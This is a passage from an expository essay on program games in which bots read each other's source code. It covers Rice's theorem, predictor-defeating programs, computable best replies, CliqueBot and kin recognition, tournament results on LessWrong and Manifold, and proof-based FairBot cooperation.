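They also looked for a scaled-down version of Rice's theorem. Replacing "program" with "circuit" and "decidable" with "efficiently decidable" doesn't work, because "outputs 0 on input 0" is nontrivial and takes one run to check. They conjectured instead that whenever a reader can efficiently decide a semantic property of circuits, a tester who knows the circuit's size can too. They could not settle this conjecture, but they showed that, if one-way functions exist, it fails for questions that need correct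 answers only for a chosen set of circuits.

In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) call the conjecture the Black-Box Hypothesis. If it is true, circuit satisfiability has no efficient algorithm, since a reader could use one to decide something that a tester can't. A proof would therefore show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Impagliazzo and colleagues also conjecture the converse, that the hypothesis is true if circuit satisfiability has no efficient algorithm. As evidence, they show that certain kinds of counterexample to the hypothesis would give a faster algorithm for circuit satisfiability.

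### Questions about running time

Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about how quickly a program runs, but a similar reduction often does:

```
SlowingBot(opponent_source):
    run M on w for length(opponent_source) steps
    if M stopped:
        count from 1 to 2^length(opponent_source)
    return C
```

SlowingBot computes the same function as CooperateBot. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length. SlowingBot runs in polynomial time if and only if M never stops on w. Therefore, no procedure can confirm polynomial running time for every program that has it.

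*The Intensional Content of Rice's Theorem* (Asperti, 2008) proves a general result about properties that can't separate two programs if they compute the same function and have similar running times, roughly within a constant factor of each other. Any such property is trivial if it is decidable, and depends only on the function if it is confirmable. *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem* (Moyen and Simonsen, 2019) gives a simpler generalisation that also applies to memory use. The property "outputs C on this text within a million steps" is still decidable. These results don't apply to it because it can separate a program from one that computes the same function but takes twice as long.

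### What this means for a player

Like Rice's theorem, these limits apply to a single procedure that has to work for every program, so someone reading the code can still prove that RoundaboutBot always cooperates. Testing could never establish this, because after any finite number of runs the bot might still defect against a text that hasn't been tried.

A player with the opponent's source code can also run it on any input, including the player's own source code, or pass it to another program, as the reader did with Lock and Checker. Source code is therefore useful mainly because the player can run particular opponents and prove things about them, not because there is a general method for reading behaviour from text.

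## Can a program that always halts still defeat its reader?

A tournament organiser might try to avoid programs like Probe by admitting only programs that always halt. An observer outside the game can then run each program until it halts. But a player has to produce a move, so its reader must always halt too.

### The contrarian program

Suppose somebody has written a predictor that takes the text of a program and the text of an opponent, always stops, and outputs C or D as its forecast of the program's move. By the recursion theorem, a programmer can put this predictor inside another program and have it examine that program's own text:

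```
Contrarian(opponent_source):
    if Predict(my_source, opponent_source) = C:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Contrarian always halts, because Predict always halts and Contrarian then makes only one comparison. It outputs D if Predict forecasts C, and C if Predict forecasts D. So Predict is wrong about this total program's move against every opponent.

For example, take a crude predictor that forecasts D if a program's text contains "return D" and C otherwise. Contrarian's text contains "return D", so the predictor forecasts D and Contrarian returns C. The predictor's author could add a line that recognises this text and forecasts C, but that would make a new predictor with its own Contrarian. Randomness doesn't help either, because, as Pérez-Acle points out, a randomised predictor that was right about each program with probability at least 2/3 could be converted into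 a deterministic one, which would also have a Contrarian.

### Why running the program is not a way out

One predictor, called Run, is right about every total program. It runs the program on the opponent's text and reports the output. If Contrarian uses Run as its predictor, it chooses a move by calling Run on Contrarian's own text, which starts a second copy of Contrarian, which calls Run again, and so on forever. Run never returns a forecast here, so it never returns a false one. This version of Contrarian isn't total, so it isn't a counterexample to Run's accuracy on total programs.

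A predictor can therefore always halt, or be right about every total program, but not both. It can't check that a program is total before running it, because no procedure can confirm this for every total program.

A player faces the same problem in a more direct form. Let A be any player that always stops. The other designer can copy A's whole text into this program:

```
SpoilerBot(opponent_source):
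    if A(my_source) = C:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

SpoilerBot ignores its input. It runs A on SpoilerBot's own text, which is what A reads in the match, and then does the opposite of what A does. So no total player can follow the rule "cooperate exactly when the opponent cooperates" against every total opponent.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this does not necessarily lower A's payoff. If A cooperates, SpoilerBot defects and A gets −1. If A defects, SpoilerBot cooperates, so A gets 3 and SpoilerBot gets −1. But SpoilerBot gives the same output on every input, so in the second case it computes the same function as CooperateBot. Every total player therefore either cooperates with a program that always defects or defects against a program that always cooperates.

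A can do worse in other games. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If A needs a match, a SpoilerBot for this game beats it every time.

### Who can run the other for longer?

Contrarian defeats a predictor only by running longer than it does. If the predictor takes at most t steps, its Contrarian takes slightly more than t, and a second predictor with enough time can run Contrarian to the end and predict it correctly. The second predictor has a slower Contrarian of its own, and so on. Two programs can't both succeed by running each other to the end, since each would have to take longer than the other.

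Philosophers had this argument about people in the 1960s. Scriven (1964), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some choices are unpredictable in principle, because someone who wants to avoid being predicted and knows as much as the predictor can repeat the predictor's calculation and then do something else. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that this assumes both parties can finish their calculations. How much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does, and there may be no pair of amounts that is enough for both.

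They traced the mistake to an ambiguity in "both can do enough calculation". A predictor could do enough to predict any given avoider, and an avoider could do enough to evade any given predictor, but it does not follow that each could do enough against the other. So every predictor has an avoider that defeats it, but no single avoider defeats every predictor. A total program cannot defeat every predictor because it outputs either C or D against a given opponent, so either the predictor that always forecasts C or the one that always forecasts D is right.

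Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider with no limit on its calculation. If the avoider can be unlimited, so can the predictor, and then neither ever finishes, as happened when we put Run inside Contrarian. They also answered another common suggestion, that the predictor should allow for the reversal by reversing its own forecast. The avoider only has to violate the final forecast, however many times the predictor reverses it.

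### What a time limit buys

Running a program for T steps settles whether it outputs C within that limit, but a clever reader might hope to get the answer sooner from the text. Pérez-Acle proves that no reader can do this for every program. The theorem concerns programs that might perform a forbidden action, but the argument is the same for cooperation:

1. Take a predictor that always decides correctly whether a program outputs C within T steps.
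2. Write a Contrarian for it, with T included in the text. Contrarian asks the predictor about itself, then returns D if the verdict is "yes" and C if it is "no".
3. If the predictor takes t steps, Contrarian takes about c·t, where c is the constant factor by which running a program inside another slows it down.
4. If c·t is comfortably below T, Contrarian moves before the limit and the verdict is wrong. An always-correct predictor must therefore spend at least about T/c steps on this program.

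Contrarian can be very short compared with T, because doubling T adds only one binary digit to the text. A program with a few hundred characters and a 100-digit binary number can therefore force the predictor to take on the order of 2^100 steps. A predictor that always takes fewer steps than running the program must sometimes make mistakes or answer "don't know".

Memory limits lead to a similar result. A program that uses m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m different states, so if it runs for more than 2^m steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. Every question about its output is therefore decidable in principle. But Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right about such programs needs at least nearly m bits of memory, and that it takes on the order of 2^m steps to check some of them.

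Pérez-Acle also built eight checkers and wrote an opposing program for each, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time, while the other seven were always wrong. One of the seven ran the program for half the limit, and another for the square root of the limit. The other five scanned the text for the forbidden action, judged by length, always approved, always refused, or flipped a simulated coin.

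Pérez-Acle's 2.2 million random programs were much easier to judge. There were 200,000 at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden action, and at every length those that did typically performed it within their first six steps. An 8-step test caught all of these programs among the shortest. Among the longest, it missed 30.2% of them, while a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

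Pérez-Acle therefore calls the obstruction "adversarial, not typical", although a test of any fixed length will fail more often as programs get longer. In a program game, the opponent's designer may also know which test the player uses and can write code that outlasts it.

### Machines that try to answer every machine

Economists met the same obstacle when they began to model players as computers. In 1987 Ken Binmore suggested that players modelled as Turing machines, the standard idealisation of a computer, could exchange complete descriptions of themselves before a game. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes his view that a rational player should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play, and so must not assume that others reason as it does. Binmore continued this work in *Modeling Rational Players* (1988), where he examined what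 it would take to model rational players as computing machines.

A player that fully met this standard would have to make the best reply to the move of any machine. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that is trivial, because defecting is the best reply to either move. For other games, Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, shows that whether a machine can do this depends on the default action that counts as a player's move if the player's machine never stops. Descriptions of games usually omit this default. Rubinstein credits many of the ideas to Binmore and to a 1990 paper by Luca Anderlini.

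In Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose a or b. They get 2 and 1 if both choose a, 1 and 2 if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. Suppose b is the default for both players, meaning the move assigned to a program that never halts. Then one program can make the best reply to every opponent by running the opponent on its own source code and copying the move. If the opponent never halts, neither does this program, so both players get b, and b is the best reply to b. The same idea works in every game where the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium. It fails in Battle of the Sexes if one player's default is a and the other's is b. An opponent that runs the program and plays the opposite move then never matches it, because the defaults also differ if neither halts.

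Rubinstein gives another game in which no machine for player 1 can always make the best reply. The default is b for both players:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays c** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Player 1's best reply to a is a, and its best reply to b is c. A machine that runs forever plays b by default, which is never a best reply, so player 1's machine has to halt to play a best reply. But if it always halts, player 2 can submit a machine that runs it and plays b if it outputs a, and a if it outputs c. Player 1 then earns 1 when c would have earned 2, or 0 when a would have earned 3.

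Player 2's machine also plays badly in the first of these cases, where it answers a with b and gets 2 when it could have had 3. This raises the question of whether a rational player has to deal with such opponents at all. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that in a natural subset of solvable games, rational play is possible against opponents who use rational algorithms themselves, and that it leads to a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible for many other combinations of games and opponents, but each needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational for all of them.

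This avoids the problem, but it gives up what Binmore asked for, because a player designed for rational opponents is not guaranteed to exploit foolish ones. Rubinstein doubts that the lack of an all-purpose machine matters much for understanding the limits of human rationality. He thinks ordinary limits on time, size and observation cause more interesting difficulties.

### Knowing the program but not the best reply

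Suppose a designer knows which program the opponent will use and that it always halts. The designer can run it to see what it does against any particular text, but may still be unable to find the best program to submit against it.

LateBot always halts, and it cooperates only with texts at least as long as the number of steps M takes to stop on w. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, some program is always a best reply to LateBot, but no algorithm can find one for every M and w. A DefectBot with enough padding earns 3 if M stops, and no program earns more than 0 if M never stops. If an algorithm could always find a best reply, running LateBot on that reply would solve the halting problem, because LateBot would cooperate if M stops and defect if M never stops.

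A stronger result is possible when the players repeat the game forever. A strategy is then a rule that chooses the next move based on the moves so far, and the payoff is the long-run average per round. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (Fortnow and Whang, 1994) describes two programs for this game that Knoblauch constructed in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1994). One has no best reply, and the other has a best reply that no program can play.

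*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) gives simple constructions of both kinds, which we can adapt to the payoffs used here. In the first kind, the opponent defects until the player first cooperates, in round t. After that, it cooperates except in rounds whose number is a multiple of t + 1. A player who defects from then on averages 3t/(t + 1), which is 1.5 for t = 1, 2.7 for t = 9 and 2.97 for t = 99. Waiting one more round always raises this average, but a player who waits forever gets 0. So no strategy, computable or not, is a best reply to this opponent.

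The second kind uses an endless series of tests, one for each program in a list of all programs numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Test t takes place in round 2^t and depends on what program t does when given the number t as input. If the program stops with output 0, the player should have cooperated in that round. If it stops with any other output, the player should have defected. If it never stops, either move is acceptable.

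```
Examiner(moves_so_far):
    n = number of rounds played so far
    for each t with 2^t ≤ n:
        run program t on input t for n steps
        if it stopped with output 0 and the player defected in round 2^t:
            return D
        if it stopped with another output and the player cooperated in round 2^t:
            return D
    return C
```

Examiner always stops, because it runs finitely many programs for finitely many steps. It doesn't know the right answer to a test when it gives the test, but it keeps running the programs, and if one of their results later shows that the player made the wrong move, Examiner defects in every round from then on.

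One strategy passes every test by cooperating in round 2^t if program t outputs 0 on input t, and defecting in all other rounds. Examiner then always cooperates, so the player gets 3 in every round except the tests in which it cooperates. Only about log₂ n of the first n rounds are tests, so they don't affect the long-run average, which is 3. No strategy can do better, because 3 is the highest payoff in the table.

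But no program can play a strategy that passes every test. Suppose a program R did. Then we could write a program S that takes a number t, plays out the game between R and Examiner up to round 2^t, and outputs 1 if R cooperates in that round and 0 if R defects. S always stops, so it has some number s on the list. If S outputs 0 on s, R should have cooperated in round 2^s, but S outputs 0 only if R defected. If S outputs 1, R should have defected, but S outputs 1 only if R cooperated. Either way, R fails test s. S plays the same part here as Contrarian did against Predict.

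So every program eventually fails a test, Examiner eventually detects the failure, and the program's long-run average is at most 0. A player with Examiner's full source code can predict each of its moves by running it, but no program can earn the 3 that an uncomputable strategy would get. Choosing the best reply requires knowing how Examiner will react to the current move in all future rounds, and that depends on which programs halt.

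Examiner averages −1 against the strategy that passes every test, so one might object that nobody would submit it. Dargaj and Simonsen answer this by placing the same tests inside an ordinary cooperative strategy that also punishes defection in the other rounds. The tests are too rare to affect the averages, so both sides still get 2 per round, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The player's side of this equilibrium is still uncomputable.

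The result doesn't depend on long-run averages either. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved a similar result for players who give later rounds less weight. According to Dargaj and Simonsen, Nachbar and Zame's strategies also form equilibria, and remain equilibria after any sequence of moves.

A similar result holds even when the player can recover from early mistakes, which Examiner never allows. Fortnow and Whang give the player a grace period by comparing its strategy only with others that made the same moves in some initial stretch of rounds, so an early mistake doesn't count against it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 4, they still found an opponent against which no program comes within ε of the best possible average payoff, for any ε below 1. This opponent is also fast, choosing each move in time polynomial in the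 round number.

### Which games and opponents cause the problem

Examiner works only if it can reward and punish the player. It can't do this in Matching Pennies, because the player can win the round whatever the opponent shows. If the player knows the opponent's program and that program always halts, the player can run it before each round to find its next move and then choose the winning reply.

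Dargaj and Simonsen prove that the answer depends on the game's payoffs. For each of the opponent's actions, the player's best reply gives a certain payoff. If the lowest of these payoffs is below the player's highest payoff in the table, some total program has a best reply but no computable one. If the two are equal, every total program has a computable best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two numbers are 0 and 3, whereas in Matching Pennies and rock-paper-scissors they are equal. An algorithm can check this for any two-player game by going through the payoff table once.

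Restricting the opponent to a finite automaton also helps. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, so it can't run longer and longer simulations as Examiner does. Nachbar and Zame note that every automaton's strategy has a best reply that an automaton can play, and that a Turing machine can always find one. Having the code can still matter a great deal. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton with n states that defects until the player has made a particular sequence of n − 1 moves. A player who has to discover the sequence by playing may need more than 2^(n−1) rounds, but one who has the automaton's description can read the sequence from it.

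## What can be achieved by comparing the text of two programs?

A player doesn't have to understand its opponent's code in order to use it. It can simply check whether it has seen the same code before. CliqueBot relies on this check alone and cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

```
CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source = my_source:
        return C
    else:
        return D
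```

If the rules don't supply my_source, CliqueBot can rebuild its own text with the template trick behind the recursion theorem. In Python the whole program takes two lines, where opp holds the opponent's text:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint("C" if opp == s %% s else "D")'
print("C" if opp == s % s else "D")
```

As in the earlier example, s % s rebuilds the program's full text. The program compares this text with opp and prints C if they are identical and D otherwise.

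When two copies meet, each receives exactly the text that it has just rebuilt. Both print C, and each player gets 2.

Suppose that player 2 submits CliqueBot and player 1 submits some other text. CliqueBot will defect, so player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Both are worse than the 2 that player 1 would get by submitting CliqueBot, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues point out that the argument works for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, because a player who deviates gets at most the payoff for mutual defection. CliqueBot also can't be exploited, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back.

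Several people had this idea separately. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, J. V. Howard did so in *Cooperation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1988), and Tennenholtz used one in 2004 to introduce program equilibrium. Howard wrote his in both English and a programming language. Filan asked Oesterheld whether the inspiration was "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that rational players should cooperate with others who reason exactly as they do. Oesterheld didn't know but remembered that some later papers mention it. CliqueBot itself does no such reasoning, since, as Filan noted, its code follows a fixed rule and doesn't calculate payoffs.

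### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The same check can enforce many agreements besides mutual cooperation. Suppose that the two players of some game agree on what each of them will do, possibly with some randomness. They can both submit this program, which also receives its role, player 1 or player 2:

```
TreatyBot(opponent_source, role):
    if opponent_source = my_source:
        return the agreed action for this role
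    else:
        return the action that punishes the other player most
```

The punishment holds the other player to their *minimax value*, the lowest expected payoff an opponent can force on a player who replies as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the punishment is to defect, and the minimax value is 0. In other games the punishment has to be random. In Battle of the Sexes, where player 1 gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and nothing otherwise, player 2 can punish by choosing a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3. Player 1 then expects 2/3 from either action. Reading player 2's code doesn't help player 1, because the code doesn't show which action will be drawn.

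Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium of a two-player game can produce a pair of expected payoffs if and only if the players can achieve that pair by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomness, and it gives each player at least their minimax value. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after an older result about repeated games in which the threat of later punishment supports a similar range of outcomes.

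TreatyBot proves one direction, since a player who submits any other text gets at most their minimax value. For the other direction, suppose an equilibrium gave a player less than that. The player could submit a program that ignores the opponent's code and randomises in the safest way. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this program guarantees the minimax value in any two-player game, so the player would gain by switching.

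The theorem allows some very unequal outcomes. Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree that player 1 will always cooperate while player 2 tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate. Player 1's expected payoff is then 0.5 and player 2's is 2.5. This is also an equilibrium, because either player would get at most 0 by submitting a different program. Comparing texts can enforce such an agreement, but the players need some other way to choose between it and mutual cooperation.

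### Why Rice's theorem does not apply

Whether a text equals a given string is a decidable, syntactic property, so CliqueBot always stops, even if its opponent would run forever.

Yet two deterministic programs with the same text and the same input must make the same choice, as with the clones discussed earlier. Two CliqueBots have the same input because each receives the other's identical text.

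Rice's theorem would apply if a mismatch between the two texts also proved that the opponent behaves differently. It doesn't prove this, and CliqueBot defects after every mismatch. We saw earlier that any player that always stops must either cooperate with some program that always defects or defect against some program that always cooperates. CliqueBot makes only the second mistake. Its designer loses nothing when it defects against CooperateBot. But it also defects against programs that would have cooperated only if it did too, and then both players get 0 when they could have had 2.

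### A space is enough to end cooperation

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls this program IsMeBot and describes its equilibrium as "highly fragile". If one player adds a comment, which has no effect when the program runs, the two versions defect against each other. They also defect if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python.

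Oesterheld gave Filan two more examples: one author might type an extra space, and another might swap the branches and write "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two people who agree to cooperate but write their programs separately will almost certainly produce different texts, especially if the programs also do other work. To match, they would have to agree on every character beforehand. Oesterheld thinks this is sometimes possible, since one player can show the other a program and ask them to submit the same one, but very difficult for people who write at different times without communicating.

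The CliqueBot rule can also be written in infinitely many ways, and each version forms an equilibrium with its own copy. No version is better than the others, so a player who hasn't communicated with the opponent can't know which one to submit.

### Twins and padded copies

A natural fix is for a program to cooperate with every program that behaves as it does. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000) examined the limits of this approach.

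Whether two programs compute the same function, which is the obvious meaning of "does the same thing", is a poor guide to whether they will cooperate with each other. QuoteBot computes the same function as CliqueBot but has a different text. When the two play each other, QuoteBot reads CliqueBot's text and cooperates, while CliqueBot reads a text that isn't its own and defects. CliqueBot gets 3 and QuoteBot gets −1.

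Nakayama proved that this happens to every such twin. Let x be a self-recognising program and z any program with different text that computes the same function.

- z cooperates with x, because x cooperates when given x's text and z gives the same outputs as x.
- x defects against z, because z's text is not x's.

Nakayama calls z "x-altruistic" because it cooperates with x, even though x defects against it, and defects against every other program. Every self-recognising program has infinitely many such twins, because padding it with code that does nothing changes its text but not its behaviour.

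No program can cooperate with all of its twins and defect against everything else. Such a program would always stop, and its output would show whether any given text computes one particular function. Computing that function is a nontrivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no program can decide it for every text. The property isn't even confirmable, since no finite number of outputs can establish that two programs agree on every input.

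What a program can do is recognise *some* of its twins. Nakayama chooses a finite list of idle instructions, which have no effect when they come at the end of a program. Two programs are kin if they are identical once we remove any idle instructions from their ends. A kin-recognising program looks like this:

```
KinBot(opponent_source):
    if strip(opponent_source) = strip(my_source):
        return C
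    else:
        return D
```

Here `strip` removes the idle instructions. It always finishes, because a text has finitely many instructions. KinBot with three idle instructions at the end cooperates with KinBot with ten, and the cooperation is mutual because padding doesn't change what a program does. Two KinBots also form a program equilibrium, because every program they cooperate with cooperates back.

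A designer could write a more thorough strip that also deletes comments and renames variables in a standard way. But it must never produce the same text from two programs that act differently. If it deleted every space, for instance, it would also delete spaces inside quotation marks, which can affect what a program does. Somebody could then write a defector that KinBot mistakes for a relative.

Rice's theorem guarantees that every safe strip, however thorough, will miss some twins, and these are treated as strangers. Nakayama's second corollary shows that a program that computes the same function as KinBot but isn't kin to it will cooperate with KinBot and all its relatives, and they will all defect against it.

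### Can kin-recognisers from different families find each other?

Two kin-recognising programs with different cores defect against each other, although both follow the same policy towards their own relatives. Nakayama asked whether they could do better by checking if the opponent is a kin-recogniser at all. Let R be any kinship relation that an algorithm can check, and let K(R) be the set of programs that cooperate with all their kin under R and defect against everyone else. Nakayama states in Proposition 3 that no algorithm can decide which programs belong to K(R).

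The paper's proof applies Rice's theorem on the grounds that some programs belong to K(R) and some don't. But the theorem also requires the property to be semantic, and Nakayama's second corollary shows that this one isn't. KinBot and a twin that isn't its kin compute the same function, but only KinBot belongs to K(R). The twin doesn't belong because every program is its own kin, and the twin defects against a copy of itself. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply directly, for the same reason that it doesn't apply to self-cooperation.

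Proposition 3 is nevertheless true, and a reduction from the halting problem proves it. For any program M and input w, the recursion theorem lets us write:

```
KinProbe(opponent_source):
    run M on w
    if R(my_source, opponent_source):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If M stops on w, KinProbe then treats every opponent as a kin-recogniser should, so it belongs to K(R). If M never stops, KinProbe never returns a choice, so it doesn't belong. An algorithm that decided membership of K(R) would therefore solve the halting problem. The proof holds for every relation R that an algorithm can check, including the one under which only exact copies are kin.

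Nakayama also says that neither membership nor non-membership is confirmable, and similar reductions prove this. KinProbe lies outside K(R) exactly when M never stops, so no procedure can confirm non-membership in every case. For membership, we can change KinProbe's first step so that it runs M for only as many steps as the opponent's text has characters, and loops forever if M stops in that time. The new program belongs to K(R) exactly when M never stops, so no procedure can confirm membership in every case either.

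So no program that always stops can cooperate with all kin-recognisers and defect against everything else. Such a program can still cooperate with relatives from two or more families if its designer lists them. Programs that search for proofs about each other can sometimes cooperate without such a list.

### The 2013 LessWrong tournament

In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Mennen (2013) reported on a contest with 21 entries on the forum LessWrong. Each entry was a function, written in the programming language Scheme, that received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Each program played every other program once but never played itself, and the rules didn't let entrants copy each other's code. CliqueBot would therefore never have faced a copy of itself and would have defected every time, as DefectBot does.

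The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Luck played a large part. Three entries that simply cooperated with everyone scored 24, 26 and 28, although they did exactly the same thing, because some of their opponents were random. One reader then ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores:

| Entry | Behaviour | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
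|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Random, mostly defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Random, half and half | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Random, half and half | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Ran its opponent, but defected in every match of the original contest | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated with the three CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Looked for particular words | 20 | 24.24 |

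Quinn's entry, which did best in the reruns, exploited the time limit. Any opponent that ran the entry twice would wait 18 seconds, go over the limit and score nothing.

The program that looked for particular words came last in both the original contest and the reruns. It cooperated with selbram's entry because that code contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with DefectBot, whose code contains none of the words "quine", "eval" or "thread".

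Oesterheld recalls a winner that contained the right words and defected anyway. If he had this tournament in mind, his description matches not the winner but selbram's entry, which tied for fourth place and came second in the reruns.

In the discussion afterwards, one commenter argued that Rice's theorem makes "I will cooperate with anyone who cooperates with me" an impossible promise, because nobody can tell whether they are dealing with a program equivalent to "me". The commenter suggested giving each program a unique name. Another replied that a program's source code is already its name, and that a program can prove that it cooperates with one particular text, but proving that it cooperates with every program that behaves the same way is much harder. Nakayama's results also distinguish between a particular text and other programs that behave the same way.

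The reply also said that Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a program from cooperating with every opponent that always cooperates and defecting against every opponent that always defects. This is true if the program may run forever against some other opponents, because it can run the opponent on an empty text and copy the result. But SpoilerBot shows that no program that always stops can do this, and in a contest with a ten-second limit every useful program has to stop.

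### An army of clones

CliqueBot's strategy makes more sense in a contest where programs often meet their own copies, such as *The Darwin Game* (2020), also on LessWrong. Each entrant began with 100 copies of a program in a shared pool, and the organiser paired the programs at random for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

In an earlier game that inspired the 2020 one, a group of players agreed to cooperate with each other and defect against outsiders. They nearly won, but one member played both sides, and the others could not enforce the agreement. For the 2020 game, one player proposed enforcing such an agreement with CloneBot, a program that checked whether its opponent had the same code. The players who joined became known as the Clone Army. A player called Measure did not join, and asked how surprised the others would be if somebody got past the check and defected.

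According to *The Darwin Game*, the two programs that led after the early rounds, MeasureBot and EarlyBirdMimicBot, were also the two that exploited "zero-days", security flaws that nobody had dealt with yet. EarlyBirdMimicBot, a member of the Clone Army, took the lead from MeasureBot between rounds 21 and 40 and eventually eliminated every other program. The proof that two CliqueBots form an equilibrium assumes that the text a program checks is the text that runs, and that a program can affect the match only through its move, so a real contest has to enforce both conditions.

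### Keyword checks on Manifold

The tournament that Filan entered took place on Manifold, a prediction market where users could also bet on the winner. The rules are in Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*. Entries were JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. Each program played a match of 1 to 100 games against every program, including itself, and had one second to choose each move. In each game, both programs scored 2 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the other scored 0. The organiser averaged the points over each match, so longer matches didn't count for more.

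Of 62 submissions, 42 survived the checks for errors, time and security. If all of them had always cooperated, each would have scored 84. The average was 59.5. Several entries chose their moves by looking for simple features in the opponent's text:

| Entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Winner, which ran its opponent to predict its moves | 85.5 |
| Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move | 66.2 |
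| DefectBot | 57.0 |
| Cooperates if the opponent's text contains "r = 1" | 55.0 |
| Cooperates if the opponent's text is longer than 15 characters | 50.1 |
| Cooperates if the opponent's text is its own or lacks the word "Math" | 48.0 |
| CooperateBot | 42.3 |

Looking for "r = 1" was an unreliable way to identify cooperators, even though programs in this tournament cooperated by setting r to 1. The program in fourth place began with "r = 1;" but immediately set r again, using a rule that made it defect against this opponent in every game. The keyword check misidentified it as a cooperator every time. The entry that looked for "Math" was meant to avoid programs that choose at random, since JavaScript's random number function is called Math.random. It also compared the opponent's text with its own, as CliqueBot does, but that helped only in the one match against itself. DefectBot's text doesn't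 contain "Math", so this entry cooperated with it.

The three entries that used simple checks of the text scored less than DefectBot, which ignored its input, though Filan thought such checks were better than nothing for an author who couldn't fit anything cleverer into the character limit. A more careful reading of the text could still do well. The entry that came fifth, with 71.3 points, analysed its opponent's code without running it.

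Each program received its own entry number and its opponent's, and some programs used these numbers instead of text to recognise each other. Two entries with identical text could also behave differently, because their inputs were different. Four programs cooperated with the winner because of its number. The winner's author had not arranged this, and calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without such help. Benjamin Cosman, who came second, had two supporters. Filan, who came third, had none, and realised only afterwards that he should have used two of his three entries to cooperate with the other one and defect against everyone else.

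The rules of Manifold's sequel therefore banned secret agreements between players. Entrants could still submit a program that cooperated only with programs whose text had an odd length, for example, but they could not tell only some of the other players about it in advance.

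## How can proofs let differently written programs cooperate?

A player that looks for a proof of what its opponent will do can cooperate with programs written differently from its own, because the proof is about the opponent's choice rather than the text of its source code.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a player, because a proof only has to show what one program does on one input, and the player can defect if it finds no proof.

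The player can search for a proof mechanically, as ContraryBot does, by going through all texts, shortest first, and checking whether each is a valid proof. An algorithm can check this because every line of a formal proof is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule.

### FairBot

Work in this area usually uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard list of axioms about the whole numbers. Since any text can be encoded as a number, PA can express statements about programs, such as "this program outputs C when given that text". Proofs are texts too, so PA can also express statements about what PA proves.

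Logicians write □φ for the sentence "there is a PA proof of φ". This sentence can appear in PA's own proofs. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that "PA ⊢ φ" also means that such a proof exists, but is a statement we make from outside PA. We assume that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will:

```
FairBot(opponent_source):
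    if PA proves "opponent_source outputs C when given my_source":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The proof can be any length. If no proof exists, a program that searches for one will run forever, so for now we count a program that never stops as defecting.

FairBot can't be exploited, because it cooperates only if it finds a PA proof that the opponent outputs C on FairBot's text, and PA is sound, so the opponent does output C. No opponent can therefore get more than 2 against FairBot. FairBot cooperates with RoundaboutBot because PA can prove that no text has a negative length. It defects against DefectBot because a sound system can't prove that DefectBot cooperates.

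If a program stops and outputs C, the record of its run is already a proof that it does so, as Duclaux and colleagues point out. FairBot, which searches for such a proof, therefore cooperates with exactly those programs that output C on its text. A program that runs its opponent and copies the move does the same. The two methods give different results when each program meets its own kind. Two programs that run each other never finish, so both count as defecting, whereas two FairBots finish and cooperate.

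### A puzzle from 2010

It isn't obvious that two FairBots should cooperate, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection would fit their code equally well. If both cooperated, each would have a true statement to prove about the other, but if both defected, there would be no cooperation to prove.

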